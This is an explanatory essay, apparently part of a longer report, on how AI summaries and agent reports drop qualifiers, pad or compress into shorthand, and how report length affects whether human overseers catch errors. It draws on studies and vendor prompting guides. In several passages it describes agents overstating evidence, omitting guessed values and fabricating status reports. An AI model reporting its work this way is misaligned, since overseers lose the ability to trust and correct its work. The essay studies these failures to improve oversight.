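A claim can also become wrong when it loses the words that limited it. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting false statements in AI output, gives an invented example. In the source text, use of digital advisory tools rose 12% among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in the third quarter of 2025. A summariser drops the region, the quarter and the type of client, and writes that adoption rose 12%. The number still matches the source, so a quick comparison would seem to confirm the claim.

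Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often this happens when models summarise science. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. Most were of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 were of full medical articles. They marked a conclusion as "generalised" if it described a whole category without saying how many of its members it applied to ("parental warmth is protective"), put a finding in the present tense, or recommended an action. They then checked whether generalised conclusions were more common in the summaries than in the originals.

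Six of the ten models did so significantly more often. For example, one trial found that weekly injections of dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. That description omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and added a general claim about safety.

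Expert human summarisers generalised less than the AI models. For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times higher in the AI summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. However, these experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might well have generalised more.

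One version of the prompt told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies. This mostly had the opposite effect, roughly doubling the odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of 100 summaries of medical abstracts contained one. Only 20 of the original abstracts did.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
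| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies in the request made them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant will think of one. They did not test this explanation, and they tried only one wording of the request.

These figures count broader wording, whether or not it is false. A summary that changed "was associated" to "is associated" scored as broader than the original, although the change of tense alone would mislead few readers. The researchers say that general, present-tense claims are sometimes justified and useful. But *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that laypeople, scientists and two leading models interpreted such claims differently, and warned that scientists who use them may unintentionally lead the public to overgeneralise.

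### Tests of newer models

The models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested date from March 2025 or earlier. The nearest test of current models, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), used a different task. It studied seven systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. "Smoothing" here means drawing a conclusion that has some support in the cited documents but is stronger or broader than those documents warrant as a whole. One report took three techniques that can each make a model cheaper to run in particular settings and concluded that together they would keep a very large model fast, although none of the evidence tested them together.

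To measure smoothing, one AI agent searched the cited documents for evidence that supported each conclusion, and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. An AI judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as materially misleading. Across four sets of questions, 25% to 27% of the conclusions from GPT Sol 5.6 were materially misleading by this measure, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Claude models had stayed closest to the originals in the earlier study, so models that summarize single papers accurately may not do as well on reports based on many documents.

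A person who scored 73 of the same conclusions agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more, so the true rates may be lower. The differences between systems are large enough that they are probably still real.

Gemini also wrote the longest reports. A long report can still compress its evidence badly and leave out important conditions. Part of the problem was that the systems had not read most of their sources. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited, and GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19%. For the rest, they relied on short extracts from search results.

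Singha Roy and colleagues then had these two systems rewrite their reports with the full documents, with instructions to match claims to evidence, or with both. Luna's share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 29% to 26% with the instructions alone and to 12% with both. Sonnet 5's fell from 61% to 44% with the instructions alone and to 25% with both. In this experiment, asking for care did help, especially when the system could also see the qualifications in the full documents. The reports with both changes were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the originals, a modest increase if the extra words state the missing conditions.

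People can still compress better than models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on material ranging from very long documents to European Union law. Raters who did not know who or what wrote each summary preferred the human one in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. They rated the human summaries as more informative and more faithful to the source, and those of GPT and Claude as more coherent. The human summaries were also shorter relative to their sources, so brevity alone can't explain what the models lost. The coherence of the GPT and Claude summaries would make their losses harder to suspect.

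### Instructions to be brief

Asking a model for a short answer may also make it more likely to say something false. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux et al., 2025) tested 17 models on 876 questions based on satirical articles and similar material. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. No such plan existed, so a good answer would reject the premise or at least say that the model knew of none. About half the questions came with instructions to be brief, such as to answer "in a few words", and the rest came with instructions that were neutral about length. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each model had presented the satire as fact.

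Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse when told to be brief, with a largest drop of 20%. The other six, among them GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed no significant difference. Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, suggests that a good rebuttal needs space, so a model told to be brief invents a short answer instead. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judges would have accepted the six-word answer "I know of no such plan". Perhaps a request for brevity also suggests that a simple answer exists, though the experiment doesn't settle this.

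Giskard, the company that ran the benchmark, sells AI testing and has an interest in showing that models need it. But it published the questions and code, so others can repeat the test. A more serious limit is that Le Jeune and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and used only questions meant to tempt a model into repeating falsehoods. The result doesn't show that asking a current agent to be brief would make it misreport its own work. It is still a reason to be careful about telling an agent to shorten its reports when they are too long.

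### Apple's news notifications

When software shortens text that is already short, it can make the text false. Apple's notification summaries used a small AI model on the iPhone to condense several alerts into a line or two. In December 2024, one summary of BBC news read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, whom prosecutors had accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself. Willison (2024) describes another case, in which the feature turned a *New York Times* headline about the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu into "Netanyahu arrested". The summary dropped the word "warrant" and so reported a court order as an arrest.

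Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) describes another alert, which announced that Luke Littler had won the final of the world darts championship before it took place. A darts fan who knew the schedule could have spotted the error from the alert alone. Most people had no such knowledge about Mangione, and the BBC's logo gave them a reason to believe the alert about him. They could have opened the article, but an alert that seems to give the whole story gives readers much less reason to do so.

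The BBC complained in December. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple replied only in January, when it promised an update to make clear that AI had written the summaries. Critics said this was not enough, and Apple then switched the feature off for all news and entertainment apps, calling the change temporary. For other apps, according to The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*, the test version of the new software put summaries in italics, warned that they might contain mistakes, and let users turn them off from the lock screen. Because every summary is in italics, readers can take the italics as a general warning but can't use them to identify the wrong summaries, and Apple removed the errors from news alerts only by ceasing to summarise news.

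### Text that only an insider can decode

A report can include the crucial fact and still fail to convey it. The agent in the migration case might have written, in the kind of shorthand that agents sometimes use:

> 1200/1200 ok. 14 null pc → town mode (NN constraint), see gpc.csv.

The agent's output does include the guess. A programmer who had planned the migration with the agent could probably work out that "pc" means postcode and "mode" means the most common value. A manager, or a programmer who joined the project that morning, would understand "ok" and might not look into the rest.

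Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *From Sparse to Dense*, studied how much information a summary can hold before it becomes hard to follow. They had GPT-4 summarise 100 news articles and then rewrite each summary four times. Each rewrite had to add one to three people, places or other specific items from the article without making the summary longer. On average, the summaries stayed at around 70 words while the number of items rose from 6.4 to 12.1. Four of the researchers then picked their favourite version for each article.

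| Version | Items in the summary | Share of first-place votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 8.7 | 30.8% |
| 3 | 9.9 | 23.0% |
| 4 | 10.8 | 22.5% |
| 5 | 12.1 | 15.5% |

The sparsest version was the least popular, and the densest was the second least popular. Agreement between the four raters was barely above chance, so the table is weak evidence for any exact optimal density. In one example, an early summary said that a cyberattack had hit the television network TV5Monde and that its director had confirmed this. The next, denser version went wrong by squeezing both facts into a clause in the middle of a sentence to make room for the size of the network's audience and the name of a partner organisation. The experiment measured which summaries people liked, not whether they understood them or could find an error. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that one-line summaries of papers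 written by modern models can also be less readable than the abstracts they replace.

A reader's ability to follow dense text depends partly on what they already know. Psychologists have studied this through cohesion, the degree to which a text spells out how its words and ideas relate. "The field was blank, so the agent guessed" is more cohesive than "Field blank. Value guessed." Editing Research's *How Less Clarity Could Improve Active Processing* (2022) describes a 1990s study in which Danielle McNamara, Walter Kintsch and two colleagues gave school students different versions of a science text. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the cohesive versions. Those who knew more did better on questions that tested deeper understanding after reading a less cohesive version, apparently because they had to work out the connections themselves.

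Later experiments have not always found this reversal. In a preliminary analysis, *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect*, by McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues, reports that prior knowledge strongly affected comprehension but cohesion had no overall effect. The benefit to knowledgeable readers is therefore uncertain, and even if it is real, it would be a poor reason to give an overseer terse reports. A student has time to work out missing connections and gains from the effort, but an overseer with ten minutes may guess them wrong. Expertise also only helps a reader reconstruct links between facts that the text contains. An experienced database engineer could decode "14 null pc → town mode" at a glance, but could not learn about the 14 postcodes from "1,200 records migrated".

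## Why models write too much, or in shorthand

Developers have reported both padding and cryptic shorthand in a single model, and the two faults probably have different causes. Some of the padding comes from training models on people's preferences. Shorthand appears mainly in long agent runs, after the model has built up a vocabulary its reader doesn't share.

### How preference training rewards length

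A language model first learns to continue text, and its developer then trains it to give answers that people like. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters pick the better of two answers to the same request. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Some developers replace the human raters with an AI judge or train on the choices without a separate reward model, but the language model still learns from which answer was picked.

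Reward models usually connect scores to choices with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The reward model has to score the longer answer 0.41 points higher to predict this, because ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41. The table applies the same calculation to three invented cases.

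| How answer A differs from answer B | Raters who choose A | Extra score for A |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as long, otherwise equal | 60% | 0.41 |
| Lacks a silent error that B contains | 55% | 0.20 |
| Lacks an obvious error that B contains | 90% | 2.20 |

Raters miss silent errors for the same reasons that overseers do, so their choices barely penalise these errors. With these figures, doubling an answer's length adds twice as many points as removing a silent error. Adding length is also easier, since a model can extend almost any answer but may be unable to find its mistakes. Developers usually also penalise the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, which limits how long its answers become.

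Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied this effect on three sets of preference data. Training raised the reward mainly by making answers longer. When they replaced the reward model with a rule that scored only length, training still produced most of the improvement seen with ordinary preference training. An AI judge measured the improvement, so some of it may reflect the judge's bias toward long answers. They found no single easy fix among the countermeasures they tried, and they traced most of the problem to reward models that picked up the length preference from their data. These were small models trained on public data, and length may matter much less in a current commercial model.

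### Correcting scores for length

AI judges used in benchmarks can also favor longer answers. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and the model's score is how often it wins. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested the baseline model against itself with different instructions about length. It won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be verbose.

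Their correction fits a regression to the judge's choices, which splits the log-odds of a win into three parts:

log-odds of a win = quality gap between the models + effect of the length difference + effect of the particular request

They then set the length effect to zero and recalculate the win rate, to estimate what the judge would have chosen if both answers had been equally long. For example, a win rate of 65% corresponds to log-odds of 0.62. If the estimated length effect is 0.40, subtracting it leaves 0.22, which gives a corrected win rate of about 55%.

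After the correction for length, the concise version of the baseline scored 41.9% and the verbose version scored 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Human voters may favour length too, so this closer agreement doesn't prove that the correction removed all of the bias. The correction also changes only the benchmark, so a developer who trains on uncorrected preferences will still reward length.

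The bias was still present in 2025. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) gave reward models and AI judges pairs of answers in which one version exaggerated a single feature: length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases, and their choices conflicted with human judgments about 40% of the time. On average, the five features correlated slightly negatively with human preferences (−0.12) but positively with a strong reward model's preferences (0.36). A reward model can therefore encourage padding and jargon that people don't want, although these averages don't isolate the effect of length.

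Developers describe their 2026 models' output lengths differently. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* reports that the model's replies are longer by default than those of earlier Opus models, and that the reports and summaries it saves as files are often longer too. Anthropic says a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, fits the length of its answers to the task, replying briefly to simple lookups and at more length to open-ended analysis. OpenAI calls GPT-5.5 more concise and direct by default. None of these descriptions explains the change in length, so they can't show how much preference training still contributes.

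Longer answers also used to have a practical benefit, because writing out the steps helped earlier models solve hard problems that required calculation. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company's rules for model behaviour advised those models to show their work before answering such problems. Reasoning models now do much of this work before they reply, so the reply no longer has to include the steps.

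### Labels the user never saw

During a long run, an agent works from its context, the text it can currently draw on. This consists of the request, its own notes, and the commands it has run with their results. A user who comes back the next morning may have seen only the request. If the agent named one of its checks "pass B" two hundred steps ago, the label is still clear to the agent from its context, so it doesn't need to repeat the definition for itself. Unless something prompts it to consider what the user has seen, it can easily write the final message as if it were another working note.

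Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* is a guide to a model that can work for hours or days at a time. It says that in long conversations with many tool calls, the model can write "dense arrow-chain shorthand", go deep into implementation detail, use overly technical phrasing, and refer to reasoning the user never saw.

The guide also says that, unless told otherwise, Fable 5 may pad its writing by surveying options it doesn't intend to pursue, explaining causes at length, or describing code changes with heavy structure. This is more likely at higher "effort", a setting that controls how much the model thinks. Padding and shorthand can appear in the same report, since a long account of rejected options can be full of unexplained labels.

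An agent can also lose facts before it starts writing. When a conversation grows too long, software may compact it, replacing the earlier part with a summary so that the agent can continue. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns that summaries requested by a customer's own software can drop constraints, decisions and exact details. It includes an instruction listing what to keep, including any problems and how the agent dealt with them. If the summary of the migration omitted the 14 guessed postcodes, the agent might no longer know about them when it wrote its report.

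### Selecting facts and writing full sentences

Anthropic's remedy for Fable 5 treats length and readability separately. To keep a report short, the model should "drop details that don't change what the reader would do next" rather than squeeze the text into fragments, abbreviations and arrows. It should write the rest in complete sentences, with the outcome first and every technical term spelled out. If it has to choose between short and clear, it should choose clear. Anthropic still allows terse notes between tool calls, where the model is writing mainly for itself.

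Suppose the migration agent goes on to look for duplicate customers, and ends with this line:

> Dedupe: pass B → 9 collisions → keep-newest; 3 w/ open inv orphaned → parked per option 2.

"Pass B" was the agent's second search for duplicates, and a "collision" is a pair of records that appear to describe one customer. "Option 2" was a plan the agent considered in its private reasoning, so the user could not look it up. A version that follows the advice might read:

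> I found nine customers with two records each. For each customer, I kept the newer record and deleted the older one. Three of the deleted records had unpaid invoices. Those invoices no longer belong to any customer, so nobody will receive a reminder for them. I listed them in unassigned_invoices.csv. Should I attach them to the newer records?

This has 60 words and takes about 15 seconds to read. It leaves out the search's name and the plan's number, and it explains what "orphaned" means for the business. The agent should also be the one to write it, because another model that received only the shorthand could expand "inv" to "invoices" but would have to guess what option 2 was.

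The rewrite still has a serious weakness because it states as a fact that nine customers had two records each, when the agent had only matched surnames and email addresses. A married couple who share a surname and an email address would look like one customer, and the agent would have deleted one of their records. The shorthand left this out too, but "pass B" might at least have prompted a question, while nothing in the clear version would. The rewrite needs one more sentence: "I treated two records as the same customer if the surname and email address matched."

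An agent is more likely to include a sentence like that if it knows what its reader needs. Anthropic separately advises users to explain their larger task, who it is for, and what the result needs to enable.

### How the advice changed for later models

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 uses few stock phrases and little unexplained jargon, but that its prose is sometimes denser than Fable 5's, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks. The suggested remedy is to tell the model to avoid "mannered prose", meaning metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement. For example, the model should write "a parameter worth varying" instead of "a dial worth turning". That should make sentences more literal, but the instruction doesn't cover sentence length or paragraph breaks, so it's unclear why it would make the text less dense.

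In a review for the technology publication Every, one team also reported mixed impressions of Fable 5.1 after a short trial. They found its explanations easier to follow, but it routinely exceeded the word counts they asked for.

Instructions written for older models can cause problems in newer ones. Some customers had told earlier, more talkative models to hold all their findings for the final response. Fable 5.1 already writes fewer progress updates, and Anthropic advises removing such instructions. It also recommends asking for a closing recap that stands on its own, because the final message sometimes covers only the last step of the task. Many customers also wrote rules against bullet points and bold text for models that overused them, and those rules can now remove structure that a reader needs. Anthropic's general guide, *Prompting best practices*, notes that the company's latest models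 are usually less verbose and may skip summaries unless the user asks for them.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section called "Make reports easy to follow", for products whose users read final reports or handoffs after long tasks. Clarity evidently still needed attention, although testers found that the model communicates more clearly than earlier Fable models, according to Anthropic's launch page (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). The guide also says that the effort setting barely changes the length of replies. Customers who lower it to get a shorter report will mostly get less thinking, so they have to ask for brevity in the prompt instead.

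These guides are good evidence that the faults occur, since a company has little reason to invent defects in its own product. They don't give the share of reports that are padded or cryptic, or a measurement to support "denser than Fable 5". Anthropic does report that, in a test, a related instruction to check progress claims against tool results nearly eliminated fabricated status reports. It reports no test of whether the writing advice helps readers catch more errors, or even understand the reports better.

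### OpenAI's settings and rules

Developers can control how long OpenAI's models' responses are with a parameter called "text.verbosity". OpenAI's guidance for GPT-5.5 gives medium as the default and recommends starting with low for concise responses. For an earlier model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* suggests setting limits in the prompt, such as three to six sentences or at most five bullet points for a typical answer.

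A verbosity setting controls how much the model writes but doesn't specify which facts matter. On the migration task, a low setting could produce either the four-sentence report or "1,200 records migrated". A fixed limit has the same weakness, because five bullet points are enough for a job with one guess but not for one with eleven. A developer could set a limit but exempt anything the agent guessed, skipped or failed to check.

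The company's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, also covers length. The 2025 versions called for thorough but efficient responses. Models were to write enough to give detailed, informative answers and complete, usable work, but keep responses short enough to save the reader's time, limit the developer's bill, and avoid being cut off at the maximum length. These considerations are sensible for a chat assistant, but they leave a model to infer that an overseer needs to see its guesses more than a list of its successes.

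OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave. Users and developers can override its defaults for tone, depth and format, and models may also adjust their style to fit the context without being asked. Readers therefore can't tell from the Spec how long a given model's reports are, or whether they contain the right facts.

### Two readers' complaints

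In *I want your own words*, the developer seanmonstar (2026) complains that language models write far too much, and that he can't tell from a long generated bug report whether the sender understood the problem well enough to answer questions about it. He is torn about such reports because the bug may be real, and he would want to fix it.

In *Write for people*, Boykis (2026) writes that she can no longer follow the descriptions of many code changes. Her example is an update to a program's dependencies, the outside packages it relies on. She considers "Bumped dependencies" a good description, and contrasts it with a generated one that begins "Performed a scheduled dependency refresh as part of ongoing maintenance practices". The longer version does later include the useful detail that the updates were only minor and patch-level, the sort least likely to break a program. A reviewer might well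 use that detail to decide how closely to look, but "Bumped dependencies, minor and patch versions only" would be enough to convey it.

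## Experiments that compare short, medium and long outputs

A report that says only "Bumped dependencies" may tell a reviewer too little, while a paragraph about ongoing maintenance practices contains more than they need. An experiment with 24 people suggests that readers catch the most errors at a length between the two. A much larger experiment found that people did no better with a summary of an AI's reasoning than with its answer alone, although the summary made them trust the AI more.

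### Outputs of 42 to 150 words

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people, most of them in professional jobs, to judge 15 outputs in which GPT-5 answered critical-thinking questions. The questions came from a modified version of the Watson–Glaser test, which many employers use to assess critical thinking. Each output gave a step-by-step analysis and then a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven of the 15, the researchers planted an error in the conclusion and left the analysis as it was.

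The outputs were 42 to 150 words long, with a median of 70. Friedman and colleagues divided them by word count into short, medium and long thirds, and used a statistical model to estimate how often people judged each kind correctly. The table gives these estimates with their 95% confidence intervals. The last row converts them to d′, which measures how well people tell faulty work from sound work.

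| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that people rejected | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Correct outputs that people accepted | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about −0.1 | about 1.0 | about 0.3 |

With medium-length outputs, people rejected more of the wrong answers but no more of the right ones, so they weren't simply more suspicious. They still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. With short outputs, they could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, rejecting 28% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones.

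The intervals are wide and overlap. A rough calculation from them suggests that medium differs from short by 2.3 standard errors and from long by 1.8, where about 2 is the usual threshold for statistical significance. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the model accounted for variation in question difficulty but not in judges' skill.

More seriously, each question came with only one output, so nobody can separate the effect of length from the effect of the question. With seven faulty outputs in three groups, at least one group had no more than two. Suppose the medium group had two, and people caught 30% of the errors in one and 78% in the other. The average would be 54%, and a single easy question would have produced the medium group's whole advantage.

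Friedman and colleagues predicted that medium-length outputs would do best. But they set the boundaries between the length groups using the word counts of the outputs they had, rather than writing the same output at several lengths. For future work, they suggest using outputs of 50, 100 and 150 words that contain the same information.

The planted errors were also unusual because the analysis was sound, so a reader could catch the error by noticing that the conclusion contradicted it. One participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Contradictions do seem to help readers, since people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. Omissions are harder to catch. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on flawed reasoning traces. Participants missed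 the error and still relied heavily on the model in 27.5% of the trials with an omission, compared with 14.5% of those with a contradiction. An agent that never mentions its 14 guessed postcodes has made an omission, and its report contains no contradiction for a reader to notice.

The longest output in the experiment takes about 38 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. The four-sentence migration report, at 67 words, would fall near the middle of the experiment's range, while the 6,000-word account is 40 times as long as the longest output. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that 70 words can be better than 45, and no evidence about outputs as long as the 6,000-word account.

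### A bare answer, a summary or a full trace

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of detail on 559 people in the United States, and registered their predictions in advance. Participants solved ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI chat window beside them. One group saw only the AI's answers, and another saw each answer with a summary of the AI's reasoning. The third group saw a full reasoning trace and then had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers chose problems so that the AI would get five of the ten right. They expected people to score higher with either the summary or the full trace than with the answer alone.

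| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 189 | 183 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Average confidence in each answer | 81% | 83% | 81% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.296 | 0.342 |

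People with the full trace solved about 0.7 fewer problems than people with the bare answer, and nothing in their estimates of their own scores suggests that they noticed. People with the summary did about as well as those with the bare answer and overestimated their scores to a similar degree. Both the full trace and the summary raised trust.

Both kinds of reasoning also made the chat more enjoyable. Participants rated it about 1.3 with either kind and 0.73 without, on a scale from −3 to 3 for qualities such as interest and excitement. Those who enjoyed it more tended to overestimate their own scores more. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people took a smooth, pleasant exchange as a sign that they were doing well, though this part of the evidence is correlational.

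Anyone who copied every answer from the AI would have scored about five. People who saw just the AI's answer averaged 6.18, so they must have solved an average of at least 1.18 of the five problems the AI got wrong. For people who saw the full trace, that minimum is only 0.46. The true numbers could be higher, because some participants probably also missed problems that the AI got right.

Participants' descriptions of how they used the chat are consistent with this. About 35% of those with the full trace mainly took their answers from the AI, compared with 28% of those with the summary. About 21% of the full-trace group worked out an answer first and then compared it with the AI's, versus 29% of the summary group. One in ten of those with the full trace found it a burden, and some asked the AI to shorten it.

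### Calculating a Brier score

The Brier score measures how well someone's confidence predicts whether they are right. It is the average squared gap between confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

A perfect score is 0, and someone who says "50%" every time always gets 0.25.

Suppose a participant solves six of the ten problems and is 80% sure of every answer. Each right answer adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64 = 2.80. Dividing by ten gives 0.28, which is close to the average for people who saw only the answer.

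If the same participant had said 60% every time, the score would be 0.24. Their confidence would match their accuracy but wouldn't show which four answers were wrong. If they had said 90% for the six right answers and 30% for the four wrong ones, the score would be 0.042. This pattern is the most useful for an overseer because it shows which pieces of work to check again.

All three groups had average scores worse than 0.25, the score they would get by always saying 50%. The full-trace group did worst, mainly because its members solved fewer problems but were just as confident. In the example, if a participant stays 80% sure but solves five problems instead of six, their score goes from 0.28 to 0.34. That difference is almost exactly the gap between the answer-only and full-trace groups.

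No format helped people tell which of their answers were wrong. The AUC for their confidence ratings was between 0.56 and 0.59 in every group, slightly above chance (0.5).

### Why the full trace may have done worse

The full traces differed from the summaries in more than length because a different model wrote them. GPT-5 wrote the bare answers and the summaries, but its full reasoning isn't available, so the researchers used gpt-oss-20b for the full traces. They picked problems on which both models scored the same, but one model's reasoning could still be harder to follow than the other's, or more persuasive when wrong.

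The button is another difference. Fernandes and colleagues included it so that people would engage with the trace and perhaps form their own view before they saw the answer. They argue that the button should have helped people, so the true harm from a full trace may be greater than they measured. But it could also have hurt, for example if some people adopted an option that the model considered partway through and never looked at its final answer. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the 0.7-point drop came from the length of the text.

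Comparing the summary with the bare answer avoids both problems but has a smaller one, because only people who saw reasoning had to rate its usefulness after every problem. Giving those ratings might have affected their trust, and it probably explains part of why sessions averaged 59 minutes with summaries and 43 with bare answers.

Other recent experiments also found that adding an explanation to the AI's answer barely improved people's accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy rose to 49.8% once they saw the AI's answer and did not rise further when they saw an explanation. This was still far below the AI's own accuracy, which they had been told was about 76%. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow the AI more often, mostly when it was wrong, and overall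 accuracy barely changed.

### Judging an answer and finding a better one

The results of the two main experiments can both be true. Even the shortest outputs that Friedman and colleagues tested included some analysis, so no group saw a bare answer. Fernandes and colleagues tested only one kind of summary. A moderately detailed explanation could be better than a terse one even if neither is better than no explanation.

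The experiments also measured different abilities. Friedman's participants only had to say whether the AI was right, while Fernandes's had to find the right answer themselves. Fernandes and colleagues' sample problem has five options, so someone who realises that the AI is wrong and guesses among the other four has a one-in-four chance of being right. If the summary had helped people spot one more of the AI's five wrong answers, their average score might have risen by only 0.25. With about 190 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed a gain that small. An overseer who can send faulty work back would still benefit from spotting the extra error.

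In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge eight AI answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The study also included answers without explanations for comparison, and each format had 25 participants.

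| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | about 0.2 |
| Summary of the trace (under 250 words) | 66.0% | 51.0% | about 0.4 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | about 0.6 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | about 0.5 |

Here people did best with the full trace or the arguments on both sides, judging about 60% of the answers correctly with either, compared with 54% when they saw only the answer. But each percentage in the table is based on about 100 judgments and has a standard error of roughly five points, so chance could have produced most of these differences.

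Palod and colleagues conclude that full traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures don't fit this well, because people shown the full trace accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. Still, the traces didn't help with the overseer's main worry, which is accepting wrong answers. People accepted about half of those with or without a trace. The arguments for and against lowered that share to 47%. With the arguments, people told right answers from wrong ones about as well as with the full trace, so the arguments may have worked mainly by making people more cautious.

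### When checking costs less than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest why explanations help only in some cases. People can accept an AI's answer with almost no effort, check it, or do the task themselves. They choose by weighing the effort against what they would gain from being right. An explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

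Suppose the overseer of the customer-record migration thinks there is a 5% chance of a serious fault. Reading the agent's account would reveal the fault 70% of the time, and missing it would mean four hours of repairs. Reading then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.70 × 240 = 8.4 minutes. The 6,000-word account takes 25 minutes to read, which is more time than it saves, but the four-sentence report takes 17 seconds and is clearly worth reading. An overseer who skips the long account may be making a sensible choice, provided that 5% is a good estimate. Vasconcelos and colleagues don't assume that people do this calculation consciously.

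Five studies with 731 people in total tested the idea. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit the AI suggested, while others also saw the AI's route to that exit drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In small and medium-sized mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit, but in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, it reduced how often they did. Following a drawn route is much easier than solving a maze of that size, but only slightly easier than solving a small one.

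Other participants got the route in words, such as "left, left, up, right", and had to trace it on the maze themselves. They accepted wrong exits about as often as people who had no explanation. The words contained the same information as the line but took far more effort to check. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this accepted no wrong exits. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

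Anyone who carefully follows the line through a maze will see the error, but there is rarely such a clear way to check the prose in an agent's report.

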